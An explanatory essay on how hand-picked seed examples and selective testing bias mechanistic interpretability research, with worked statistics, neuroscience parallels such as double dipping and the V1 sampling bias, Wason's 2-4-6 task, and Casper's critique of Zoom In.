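# How hand-picked examples bias interpretability research

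## How interpretability researchers go from examples to explanations

In mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research, researchers try to explain how a neural network arrives at its outputs by examining the numbers it computes along the way. The field exists because engineers don't design a network's workings directly. They write a training procedure that adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights, and nobody can tell what the network has learned just by reading the finished weights. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) holds that people understand a network when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach some other practical goal, such as controlling it.

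Researchers can't examine every possible input, so a project normally begins with a few, such as the twenty sentences on which a neuron is most active or a few dozen prompts that the model completes correctly. Researchers use these inputs, called seed examples, to form a hypothesis about what some part of the network does. The choice of seed examples affects which mechanisms researchers find, how they describe them and what they miss.

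### Units, activations and features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers, which the model's layers then transform in turn. A neuron is a single position in such a list. More generally, a unit is any part of the network that gives one number per input, and that number is the unit's activation. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes an easy case in which a neuron's activation is large at the word "blue" and close to zero everywhere else, and raising or lowering that activation shifts the model's output towards or away from blue things. A researcher can safely label that neuron "blue".

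Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. It responds to whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, rather than to some subtle quality that cats and cars share. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text.

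The leading explanation for why one neuron responds to several features, meaning distinct properties of the input, is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones in directions at right angles to each other and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, it began to store extra ones in directions that overlapped. Because of the overlap, one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours. But rare features seldom occur together, and a nonlinear step in the network can filter out the faint signals, so the network often does better by storing the extra features. Each neuron then helps represent several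 features and responds to all of them.

Superposition is probably not the only reason neurons have several meanings. Bricken and colleagues give a small calculation in which a neuron acquires two meanings without it. Suppose a network has one neuron, which either fires or does not, and must predict the next token in four equally common kinds of text, each with its own correct continuation. If the neuron fires for one kind only, the network is right a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three options, for an average loss of (3/4) ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two kinds, the network always guesses between two options, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Because the second loss is lower, training favours the neuron with two meanings, which is harder to interpret.

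A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the most popular attempt to undo the mixing. It is a second, much simpler network, which researchers train to rewrite the first network's activations. Given a list of activations x, it produces the approximation

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + f₃(x)d₃ + …

where b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction and each f(x) is the strength of one feature on that input. Training penalises the gap between x and its reconstruction, and also the total strength of the features in use. The second penalty drives most of the strengths to zero, so that a few active features out of many account for any one input. Bricken and colleagues trained such networks on 8 billion samples from a layer of 512 neurons, and studied most closely a version with 4,096 features. The hope is that each feature has one meaning.

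That hope has had a mixed record. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced activations inside GPT-4 with the output of an SAE with 16 million features, the model's performance fell to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested hundreds of SAEs and found that the features contributing most to the total activation were systematically harder to interpret than the others. An SAE's features also depend on its training text. Sharkey and colleagues review work by Kissane and colleagues, which found that SAEs trained on general web-style text mostly lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat transcripts had one. The choice of training text therefore affects which features are available to interpret. Features, like neurons, also come without labels, so someone still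 has to look at the inputs that activate each one and decide what they have in common.

### Circuits, ablation and faithfulness

A label describes only one unit. To explain a whole behaviour, such as choosing the right verb form, researchers look for a circuit, a small part of the model's computation graph that carries out the behaviour. The graph's nodes may be neurons, SAE features or larger components such as attention heads, which move information from one token to another. Its edges are the paths along which information flows. Barez and colleagues note that researchers looking for a capability's circuit define the capability by a dataset of prompts that exercise it, and count the circuit a success if it recovers the model's performance on that dataset. The prompts therefore help define what the circuit explains.

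To find out which components of a model matter, researchers use ablation, which means replacing a component's activation with zero, its average over a dataset or its value on another input, and observing what changes. Using a value from another input is called activation patching. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example. A researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores one component's activation, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with the stored activation in place of that component's own. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component matters for recalling where landmarks are.

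Patching can only reveal what differs between the two prompts, so a researcher's choice of prompts determines which parts of the computation it can detect. Sharkey and colleagues use a similar pair, about the capitals of France and Italy. Swapping activations shows which components carry the difference between Paris and Rome, but not which components establish that the answer should be a city, because both prompts call for one.

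Once there is a candidate circuit, the standard score for it is faithfulness, which measures how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything else is ablated. The formula in common use, which appears in Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, is

f = (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty))

Here m is a measure of the behaviour, averaged over a dataset; m(full) is its value for the intact model, m(C) its value with everything outside the circuit C ablated, and m(empty) its value with everything ablated. For example, on prompts such as "The teachers", m could be the average margin by which the model prefers the correct verb form ("are") to the wrong one ("is"). If m is 4.0 for the intact model, 3.3 with only the circuit intact and 0.5 with everything ablated, then f = (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.8, and researchers would say that the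 circuit recovers 80% of the behaviour.

Because m is an average, errors on different prompts can cancel. If the circuit gives a margin of 6.5 on one prompt and 1.5 on another, where the full model gives 4.0 on both, f is exactly 1 although the circuit is wrong both times. Sharkey and colleagues cite work by Miller and colleagues in which performance varied so much within a task that a circuit could match the average well and individual prompts badly. The score can also exceed 1, which means the circuit overshoots the full model. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports circuits for two kinds of garden-path sentence (a sentence whose opening invites a wrong reading), one with a faithfulness of 0.20 and the other with 3.48.

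The kind of ablation also matters. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), good scores were substantially easier to obtain with activation patching than with mean ablation, but the resulting circuits were unsatisfying on inspection. A better method can also change how suitable a unit seems. In a small model, Marks and colleagues explained most of a verb-agreement behaviour with fewer than 100 nodes when they used SAE features, but needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) read the neurons at an earlier point inside the layer, used a better method for ranking them and studied a larger model. With these changes, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness.

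An explanation can score high and still be wrong. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where they also go through the same internal steps. The formula above measures behavioural faithfulness. Two different procedures can give the same output on every prompt in a dataset but differ on a new prompt.

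### From a first look to a published claim

In most projects, a researcher chooses a behaviour or a unit, looks at seed examples, states a hypothesis, tests it and publishes. At each stage, some inputs or results are left out.

Researchers make their first choice of examples before they inspect any activations. Sharkey and colleagues describe circuit research as starting with a task that the model can perform and a dataset on which it performs it. This tends to exclude prompts on which the model fails, along with whatever causes those failures. Researchers have also deliberately picked tasks that are simple to define and study, which Sharkey and colleagues call "streetlight interpretability", after the story of a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there.

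Researchers next collect seed examples. For a single unit, they usually run the network over a large collection of inputs (the probing dataset), sort the inputs by the unit's activation and read the ones at the top (the top-activating examples). The dataset limits which inputs can appear, and reading only the top of the list then hides those that activate the unit only moderately. For a circuit, researchers more often write the prompts themselves, typically from a template in which one or two words change.

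A person or a language model then reads the examples and forms a hypothesis about what they share. Sharkey and colleagues warn that people may project familiar concepts onto a network that uses unfamiliar ones. They also cite a 2014 finding by Szegedy and colleagues that arbitrary directions in activation space, which nobody has reason to think the network uses, often yield plausible explanations too. An obvious theme in the examples is therefore weak evidence that the unit is a real building block of the computation.

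Testing should catch such mistakes, but the researcher must also choose the test inputs. Arora and colleagues, following Marks and colleagues, find each verb-agreement circuit on 300 pairs of sentences and evaluate it on 40 other pairs. This guards against a circuit that works only for particular sentences, but offers little protection against one that works only for a particular sentence pattern, since both sets come from the same template. Random test inputs can miss what a feature responds to. Zhang and Wang imagine a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about one token in ten thousand, so a random test set may well contain neither.

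Researchers usually revise their hypothesis and design new experiments several times before they are satisfied, but Sharkey and colleagues observe that papers rarely show this process and present only the final description. The published result may also be a reduced version of what the researchers found. For a case study, Marks and colleagues set a strict threshold so that they could annotate every node by hand. The resulting circuit has 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21, which means it explains about a fifth of the behaviour. They report this figure openly, but a reader who remembers only the diagram will overestimate how much the circuit explains.

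### Hypotheses and evidence

Researchers have to start from a few examples, because they can't form a hypothesis from a unit's activations on a billion tokens without looking at some of them. A few striking examples are often the quickest way to a good idea. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) blame overreliance on intuitions from individual examples for illusory progress in the field, but they still want researchers to use intuition as a starting point, provided that it leads to a clear, falsifiable hypothesis.

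Problems arise when researchers use the same examples to form an explanation and then as evidence for it. Suppose the top twenty inputs for the neuron that responds to citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text all happen to be Korean. The researcher labels the neuron "Korean text", and the label fits all twenty. But the researcher wrote the label to fit those inputs, so it would have fitted them whether or not the neuron responded to anything else. To distinguish "Korean text" from "Korean text and HTTP requests", the researcher needs inputs that played no part in suggesting the label and on which the two descriptions disagree. Sharkey and colleagues write that "conflating hypotheses with conclusions has regrettably been commonplace" in the field.

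Few published labels rest on nearly as much work as Olah and colleagues did in 2020 to argue that certain neurons in InceptionV1 detect curves. Images that strongly activated the neurons were one of seven lines of evidence. They also looked at images that activated the neurons moderately, and found less perfect curves. They drew artificial curves at many orientations, along with straight lines and sharp corners, and found that the lines and corners did not excite the neurons, as expected. They rotated images until one neuron stopped responding and the neuron for the next orientation started. They read the connecting weights, then set weights by hand to build their own curve detector, which behaved much like the original. They still allowed that the neurons might, in rare cases, respond to something else.

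An interpretability illusion is an explanation that looks convincing on the evidence examined but does not describe what the model does. A label can be an illusion because its author looked at too narrow a set of inputs. For example, neurons in the language model BERT seemed to mean different things in different datasets. Illusions can also have other causes. Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023 that patching activations along a single direction can change a model's output by activating a normally dormant pathway, which makes the direction seem to hold information that the model does not use there. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues argue that this notion of an illusion would also include good explanations, and that the cases found in practice are artefacts of how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their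 method.

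## How selecting examples distorts a conclusion

The choice of seed examples can lead a researcher to a wrong conclusion in at least five ways. These often occur together, but a precaution against one may not prevent another. For instance, reading fifty top-activating examples instead of ten may make no difference.

### Choosing examples by their activation

In a hypothetical dataset of 100,000 texts, a unit fires on 1,000. These are all 100 legal texts, with an average activation of 8, and all 900 texts that contain dates, with an average of 4. Within each group, the activations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

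A researcher sorts the texts by activation and reads the top ten. The tenth-strongest legal text has an activation of about 9.3. To match that, a date text would have to be more than five standard deviations above its group's average, which happens less than once in ten million draws. All ten texts are therefore legal, and the researcher labels the unit "legal text", although the label fits only a tenth of the texts on which the unit fires.

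Reading further down the list hardly helps, because the strongest date text typically has an activation of about 7.2, and nearly eighty legal texts rank above it. The top ten also exaggerate how strongly the unit fires. Their activations average about 9.7, compared with 8 for legal texts in general and 4.4 for all texts on which the unit fires.

Statisticians call this selecting on the outcome, because the researcher picks cases by the quantity that needs explaining. Even if strong activations should count for more in choosing a label, and each text is weighted by its activation, the legal texts contribute only 800 of a total of 4,400, or 18%. The top ten show what activates the unit most strongly, which is only part of what it responds to.

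### Missing rare cases

The researcher could instead pick ten texts at random from the 1,000. About nine would contain dates, and there is a 35% chance that none would be legal texts. Random sampling avoids the bias towards strong activations, but a small random sample often misses uncommon cases.

If a mechanism operates on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that n random inputs all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a mechanism that operates on 5% of inputs, ten random examples have a 60% chance of missing it, since 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60. A researcher needs 59 examples for a 95% chance of including at least one such input. In general, the researcher needs roughly 3/p examples, which is about 300 for a mechanism that operates on 1% of inputs and about 3,000 for one that operates on 0.1%. These numbers are optimistic, because a researcher who finds only one odd case may dismiss it as a fluke. For a 95% chance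 of finding at least two cases of the 5% mechanism, the researcher needs 93 examples.

The formula gives no assurance about hand-picked examples, because it assumes that every draw is independent and has the same chance p of hitting the mechanism. When a researcher writes prompts from a template, that chance depends on the template and may be zero. If a mechanism operates only on questions and the template produces only statements, the prompts will miss it whether there are 59 or 5,900 of them. In the example of legal texts and dates, dates make up 90% of the texts on which the unit fires. Ten of those texts chosen at random would include no dates about once in ten billion tries, while the top ten include none practically every time.

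### Testing an idea on the data that suggested it

A theme drawn from a set of examples will fit those examples, however the researcher picked them. A reader looking for a theme in ten random texts could notice, say, 200 properties, such as a place name, a number or a complaint, each true of 30% of all texts and independent of the others. Any one property has about a 1% chance of holding for seven or more of the ten texts, but there is an 88% chance that at least one of the 200 will. The reader will therefore usually find a theme that fits most of the texts, but the same theme will fit only about three of ten new texts.

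Neuroscientists call this problem circular analysis or double dipping. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) defines double dipping as using one dataset both to select what to analyse and to analyse the selection, and warns that this distorts the results and invalidates statistical tests unless the result is independent of the selection. A simulation on the website of the MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, shows how. The simulated brain region responds equally to conditions A and B, and not at all to C and D. A researcher selects the spots where the measured response to A exceeded the response to D, then compares A with B in those spots. The comparison shows a significant difference (p < 0.01) even though none exists, because the selection favoured spots where random noise had raised the measurement for A, but not spots where it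 had raised the measurement for B. When the researcher uses separate data to choose the spots, the false difference disappears.

Sorting cases into groups can have the same effect. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (2019) describes researchers who see no overall change in a population of neurons after some treatment, and then split the neurons by their activity beforehand. The quiet neurons now seem to have become more active and the busy ones less. This can happen even if every neuron fires at 10 spikes per second throughout. If each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 2, the half with the lower first measurements will average 8.4 the first time and 10 the second, and the other half will go from 11.6 to 10.

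An artificial network normally gives the same activation for the same input, so chance enters through the choice of inputs rather than through measurement noise. Ten texts from a large dataset share some features by chance, and a label the researcher writes to fit them may describe those features.

Double dipping was common even in leading journals. Begley (2009), in *Brain Imaging and (More) Voodoo, But Politer*, reported that Kriegeskorte and colleagues had checked the 134 functional brain-imaging papers that five top journals published in 2008 and found at least one case in 57 of them. The conclusions of those 57 papers may still be true, but a circular test is weak evidence for them because it can favour a false hypothesis as well as a true one. Statisticians have since developed methods for drawing valid conclusions after a selection, known as selective inference. Maleki, Sen and colleagues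 (2026), in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, count these methods among the prominent tools of their field. The methods generally require an exact account of how the selection happened, which a researcher who noticed a theme while reading can't easily give.

*Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* (2023) extends the idea from noise to existing knowledge. A researcher who compares a new hypothesis with a strawman, instead of with a benchmark that includes what the field already knows, may present old knowledge as a discovery. In interpretability, a researcher might show that a unit fires more on legal arguments than on random text. If colleagues already know the unit responds to formal English, the comparison shows nothing new, because legal arguments are formal and most random text isn't. The useful comparison is with formal text on other subjects.

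### Searching many units and reporting the best

Each additional unit that a researcher examines is another chance to find a pattern by accident. In one experiment, readers saw a pattern in 14% of randomly assembled sets of examples. At that rate, a researcher who looks at 25 independent sets has a 98% chance (1 − 0.86²⁵) of seeing at least one pattern, and will see three or four on average. To keep the chance of any false pattern below 5% across all 25 sets, the researcher would need a standard that only 0.2% of random sets could meet.

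Bricken and colleagues' dictionary has 4,096 features. If every feature in a dictionary that size were meaningless, a 14% false-positive rate would still make more than 570 look meaningful. A paper that showed only the best twenty would be impressive, but readers would learn nothing about the rest.

Reporting only the best-scoring unit also inflates scores for labels that are partly right. If 25 units have labels that each correctly predict 70% of activations in the long run, and a researcher tests each label on 20 examples, there is a 60% chance that at least one label will score 90% or higher. If the researcher reports only that unit, they will overstate how good its label is, even though the score on those 20 examples is accurate. This error can arise even if the examples played no part in writing the label, because the researcher still used them to choose which unit to report.

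A reader can judge a striking example only by knowing how many candidates the researcher looked at.

### Testing only the cases expected to fit

New test examples don't help much if they are all of a kind that the hypothesis already covers. Wason (1960) demonstrated this with a number puzzle in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*. He told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule, which they had to discover by proposing other sets of three numbers and giving a reason for each. He told them whether each set fitted, and they were to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order".

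Only six students got the rule right at their first announcement. Thirteen announced one wrong rule, nine announced two or more, and one never announced any. The most common first mistake was "increasing by two". One student, who gave up after 45 minutes, tried 1, 3, 5, then 16, 18, 20, then 99, 101, 103. She was told each time that the numbers fitted the rule, and concluded that they could "hardly have any other connection".

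Students whose first rule was correct proposed eight sets on average before announcing it, and those whose first rule was wrong proposed fewer than four. Wason also counted how often a student's sets were incompatible with the reasons the student had given so far. Students whose first rule was correct averaged 1.79 incompatible sets for every compatible one, and the others averaged 0.24. In 18 of the 22 cases where the first rule was wrong, the student's reason for the first set became at least part of the rule they announced. Fifteen of these 22 students had tried no incompatible set, so their ideas never faced a test that could have disproved them.

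Trying a set that doesn't fit the true rule won't expose the mistake either. A student who believes the rule is "increasing by two" and tries 6, 4, 2 will hear that it doesn't fit, which is the case under both rules. The student needs a set such as 2, 4, 7, which breaks the supposed rule but fits the true one. Similarly, a researcher who has labelled a unit "legal text" learns little from seeing that it doesn't activate on recipes, if a unit for legal texts and dates wouldn't activate on them either.

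The students often kept the same approach even after being told they were wrong. In 16 of 31 cases, the next set a student tried after announcing a wrong rule still fit that rule. Three students announced their old rule again in new words, apparently believing they had changed it.

Wason took the results as evidence that few intelligent adults spontaneously try to refute their own beliefs. He considered other explanations, such as that the students were used to number puzzles with one right continuation and that they found the true rule too trivial to entertain. But he pointed out that most of them had chosen a strategy that tended to keep them from finding the rule.

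Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, disputed the general lesson. They described the students as following a positive test strategy, which means checking cases where the hypothesis predicts a "yes". This is different from trying to avoid refutation, because a positive test can fail. It couldn't fail in Wason's task only because every set that increases by two also increases. With a different true rule, the same guess would have met a different fate:

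| True rule, if the guess is "increasing by two" | How the rules relate | Tests that can refute the guess |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers | The guess is too narrow | Only sets that break the guess |
| Three even numbers | The rules partly overlap | Sets of both kinds |
| Consecutive even numbers | The guess is too broad | Only sets that fit the guess |
| Decreasing numbers (impossible here, since 2, 4, 6 fits) | The rules have no case in common | Sets of both kinds; any set that fits the guess will do |
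| Increasing by two | The guess is right | None |

A researcher doesn't know in advance which row applies, but Klayman and Ha showed that a rough idea of the sizes involved is often enough to choose a test. Let p be the fraction of all cases that have the property of interest, and suppose the hypothesis picks out the same number of cases. Then the cases that it wrongly includes are as many as those that it wrongly leaves out. Positive tests search for these errors among a fraction p of all cases, and negative tests among the remaining 1 − p. The chances of refutation therefore have the ratio

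(chance that a positive test refutes) / (chance that a negative test refutes) = (1 − p) / p

Suppose a unit fires on 1,000 texts out of 100,000, and a label for it also picks out 1,000 texts, half of which make the unit fire. A random text that fits the label will refute it half the time, while a random text that doesn't fit will refute it about once in 200 tries. The text that fits is therefore 99 times as likely to refute the label. Most properties that people investigate are rare, so Klayman and Ha concluded that positive testing, which means checking cases that fit the hypothesis, is often a sensible strategy.

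Their argument depends on the hypothesis being about as broad as it should be, and a label that comes from top-activating examples is often too narrow. For example, "legal text" is too narrow a label for the unit that fires on both legal texts and dates. If the researcher tests that label only on more legal texts, the unit fires every time, so the tests can't show that the label is wrong. Only 0.9% of random non-legal texts refute it, so the researcher would need to test about 330 of them for a 95% chance of finding at least one that does.

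Klayman and Ha also analysed a test that works much better here, in which the researcher starts from cases known to have the property, rather than cases that fit the hypothesis, and checks whether the hypothesis covers them. For the unit, the researcher would draw texts at random from the 1,000 on which it fires. Nine in ten contain dates and refute the label, so two draws give a 99% chance of finding at least one text that refutes it. The top-activating examples don't provide this test, even though the unit fires on all of them, because sorting by activation has removed the texts that would refute the label.

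Which errors matter most depends on the purpose. In Klayman and Ha's examples, an employer may worry more about hiring an incompetent person than about overlooking a good one, while a doctor dealing with a serious infectious disease would rather treat someone unnecessarily than miss a case. A researcher who wants to use a unit to detect dangerous requests is in a similar position to the doctor if missing one would do more harm than a false alarm. Testing the unit only on typical dangerous requests won't show how many unusual ones it misses.

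Klayman and Ha also describe an experiment by Tweney and colleagues that made Wason's task much easier. The experimenters called increasing sets DAX and all other sets MED, and asked for both rules. Participants ran even fewer negative tests than usual, but they had two hypotheses and tested each with cases they expected to fit. Since every set was either DAX or MED, positive tests of the MED rule also tested the limits of the DAX rule.

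### How biased samples shaped the study of the visual cortex

Neuroscientists encountered several of these problems at once in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. By the early 2000s they had decades of recordings and a widely accepted standard model. In this model, a V1 neuron computes a weighted sum of the brightness of each part of an image, and a few further steps turn the sum into a firing rate. In 2005 Bruno Olshausen and David Field argued that as much as 85% of what V1 does remained unexplained.

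Olshausen restates the argument in his section of *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?*, a joint review by Carandini, Demb and colleagues (2005). The estimate combines the share of neurons that researchers had studied properly with the share of those neurons' behaviour that their models could predict. Researchers usually found neurons by moving a single electrode until it picked up activity, which favours neurons that fire often. Estimates based on the brain's energy use suggest that neurons in primate cortex average less than one spike per second, but many studies reported background rates well above that. Olshausen and Field estimated that researchers may have missed up to 60% of V1 neurons because of this bias.

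*What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, a set of lecture slides by Olshausen from 2004, models firing rates with an exponential distribution, in which many neurons are quiet and a few are busy. If the true average is 1 spike per second and researchers notice only neurons that exceed that rate, they miss 63% of the population, and the neurons they record average 2 spikes per second. Olshausen adds smaller losses for neurons with weak electrical signals and for neurons that didn't respond to the test images, and calls it "generous" to say that researchers had adequately sampled 40% of the population. For the neurons they studied, models typically explained 30 to 40% of the variation in responses to natural scenes. Multiplying that by the 40% sampled gives 12 to 16%, which leaves about 85% of V1 unexplained.

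The choice of images also added bias. Researchers mostly used spots, bars and striped patterns, partly because these suited the mathematics of the standard model and partly because they matched what researchers already expected neurons to detect. Researchers couldn't test every possible image, since even a patch of eight by eight pixels with 64 shades of grey allows more than 10¹⁰⁰ images. But when neurons respond nonlinearly, their responses to simple patterns may not predict their responses to complex scenes. Olshausen also blamed a preference for telling a story, which encourages researchers to show where a theory works rather than where it fails. He noted that some recent studies had questioned even the familiar division of V1 neurons into "simple" and "complex" cells, which might be an artefact of how researchers analysed the data.

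Other parts of the review show how much a good result can depend on the test. Researchers fitted a model to the responses of a neuron in a guinea pig's retina to random flicker, and the model explained 81% of the variation in the neuron's responses to new flicker. Jonathan Demb, who wrote that part, warned that the model's performance would fall quickly with almost any change to the stimulus, such as a different contrast. David and colleagues fitted separate models to V1 responses to striped patterns, rapid sequences of natural images, and films that imitated natural viewing. Each model predicted new responses better for the class of images it was fitted to than for the other classes.

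The 85% figure is a rough estimate, and Olshausen's co-authors did not all share his pessimism. Carandini and colleagues note that nobody had yet built a V1 model with most of the known nonlinear mechanisms and tested it on natural films, so some of the unexplained variation may have come from effects that researchers already understood but had left out. The gap in sampling was easier to address. *Sharing neurophysiology data from the Allen Brain Observatory* (2023) describes a survey that used standard methods to record more than 63,000 neurons across six areas of the mouse visual cortex, whereas researchers in much of the earlier work had tuned images by hand to single neurons. Interpretability researchers can record every unit in a network they have access to, so their samples need not have an electrode's bias, but they introduce a similar bias when they study only the units that fire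 strongly or have an obvious theme.

The reviewers also disagreed about where to begin. Some wanted to build models from simple stimuli and use natural scenes only to test them. They cited Hodgkin and Huxley, who worked out how nerve impulses arise by holding a cell's voltage at fixed levels, and probably would not have found their equations by imitating the complex currents of a living brain. Others argued that researchers should first explore widely with natural images, because neurons deep in the visual system may respond to aspects of a scene that no simple pattern contains. Both groups agreed that an adequate model must predict responses to arbitrary stimuli, including natural ones, and that many standard models had never been tested this way.

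## Choosing which behaviours and components to study

An interpretability researcher can record every neuron in a network but can explain only a few in a paper. Before labelling any unit, the researcher has to choose which behaviour to explain and which parts of the network to examine. Researchers tend to choose behaviours that are simple to define and that the model performs well, and to publish those whose mechanism looks tidy.

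### Behaviours that suit the method

Circuit research works best on behaviours with a short prompt, one correct next word and an obvious wrong one, such as completing "The capital of France is". Summarising a dispute fairly is a poor fit because no single number can measure how well the model has done it. Sharkey and colleagues warn that success on easy tasks gives a misleading impression of how hard it would be to explain an arbitrary one. They add that attempts to explain arbitrary circuits have been less successful, though they cite only one study, by Nanda and colleagues in 2023.

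Choosing behaviours that the model performs well and scoring circuits by faithfulness also affect which components researchers find. Some components push against the correct answer, and others matter only after researchers ablate a main component. Sharkey and colleagues report that circuit-finding algorithms handle both kinds poorly.

A component that is easy to interpret may not be important. Some neurons in image classifiers fire for a single class of object, and researchers once hoped to understand networks through them. According to Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) in *Position*, Leavitt and Morcos found in 2021 that these selective neurons harmed performance, and Ranadive and colleagues explained them in 2023 as a leftover from early training. A researcher who studied only the neurons with the clearest meanings would have learned little about how the finished network classifies images.

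Once one group has explained a behaviour, others reuse it. In *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire tried a newer method on the small language model GPT-2 Small. They chose the "greater-than" task, in which the model has to complete a span of years with a later year, because other researchers had already worked out its circuit. Birardi (2025), in *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, tested an automated method on five prompts, including well-known ones about capital cities. Both choices are reasonable, because a known circuit gives researchers something to check a new method against, and Birardi notes that an experienced analyst can need about two hours to interpret a single prompt by hand. But if researchers try every new method only on problems that an earlier method solved, they don't learn how well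 it works on other problems.

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, urged the field to analyse problems that matter, not only toy problems that demonstrate a method. Two large teams have moved in that direction. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it considers important for AI safety and well suited to its skills. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar shift at the AI company Anthropic, whose team now helps investigate real incidents of misbehaviour. These incidents are useful to study partly because nobody chose them for having a simple mechanism.

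### Casper's criticism of *Zoom In*

In 2023, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper criticised interpretability work that relies on hand-picked examples. One of his main examples was *Zoom In*, a paper by Olah and colleagues. According to *Distill*, a summary of the paper in the newsletter Dynamically Typed, they supported the claim that neurons represent meaningful features with detectors for curves, dog heads, and boundaries between fine and coarse texture. They supported the claim that features form understandable circuits with circuits for curves and dog heads, and one that connects cars with dogs.

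Casper objected that Olah and colleagues had picked a few neurons and weights out of a large network and told a story about how they worked, without correcting for the many others they could have picked. He thought the curve circuit was a great hypothesis, but considered neurons that seem to connect sensibly weak evidence for it. Even if a subnetwork can perform a task, the full network may perform it differently. He cited 2020 work by Ramanujan and colleagues, which showed that researchers can get a network to do a task just by deleting the parameters that don't help.

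Casper also compared the cover images of a 2017 paper by Olah and colleagues with arbitrary examples from a public collection. The paper was about feature visualisation, a technique that generates an image to activate a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. The cover images are easy to describe, but Casper found the arbitrary examples much murkier and said that in his experience the murky ones were typical. His examples came from a deep layer of a different network, so the comparison was not like-for-like, but a reader of the 2017 paper had no easy way of telling how typical its cover images were.

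Casper's larger worry was that hand-picked examples could steer the field toward less useful methods. Suppose one method gives an elegant explanation for 5% of neurons and nothing for the others, while a second gives a plain but usable explanation for 60%. If papers show only their three best examples, the first method will look better, and researchers will spend their time improving it. An engineer who needs to find a fault in a deployed system would rather have the second, because the fault is unlikely to be in the 5% of neurons that the first method explains.

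He applied the same reasoning to tasks. The papers he reviewed didn't explain their choice of task, so readers couldn't rule out that the authors had tried several and kept the one that worked. He asked researchers to describe how they choose tasks. He also argued that toy tasks give researchers an unrealistic advantage, because a person can easily guess how a network might solve them, whereas people use neural networks for problems whose solutions nobody can write down.

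That last argument is too strong, because a simple task can have a surprising mechanism. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. A person would add the numbers and carry, but the network used a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as combinations of waves. Researchers understood this only in retrospect. Still, the mechanism for a simple task is likely to be smaller and cleaner than most mechanisms in a large language model.

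### What one example can prove

A researcher who claims only that a mechanism exists needs one well-tested case, even if it is unusual and was chosen deliberately. In the same way, a single platypus is enough to prove that some mammals lay eggs. *Curve Detectors*, a follow-up to *Zoom In*, gives a reason of this kind for studying one family of neurons closely. Researchers disagreed about whether neurons represent meaningful features at all, and a few thoroughly examined neurons can show that some do.

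The curve neurons passed more demanding tests than most. The seven lines of evidence from Olah and colleagues included moderate activations and artificial drawings. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues later reconstructed the curve-detecting algorithm from the network's weights in *Curve Circuits* (2021). Casper accepted that the work on curves left little room for doubt, but still objected that detecting curves is a very simple task.

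One example proves that a mechanism exists only if the researchers have understood the example. In InceptionV1, a feature for cars appeared to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues interpreted this as superposition, meaning that the network had stored the car feature among unrelated neurons so that later neurons could read it back out. Nick Cammarata, a co-author, withdrew that interpretation in October 2026. He writes in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that no later neuron reads the combination. The circuit was the only one of its kind shown in *Zoom In* and the only one he has ever seen, and he knows of no other published example.

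He has also changed his mind about the famous neuron for cat faces and the fronts of cars, and now thinks it responds to a V shape found in both.

By his account, examples like these convinced much of the field that networks are tangled, and that researchers have to untangle them with a tool such as a sparse autoencoder before studying them. Another reason was that Elhage and colleagues had produced superposition in tiny networks. This is good evidence that superposition can happen, but it doesn't establish how often it happens in large networks.

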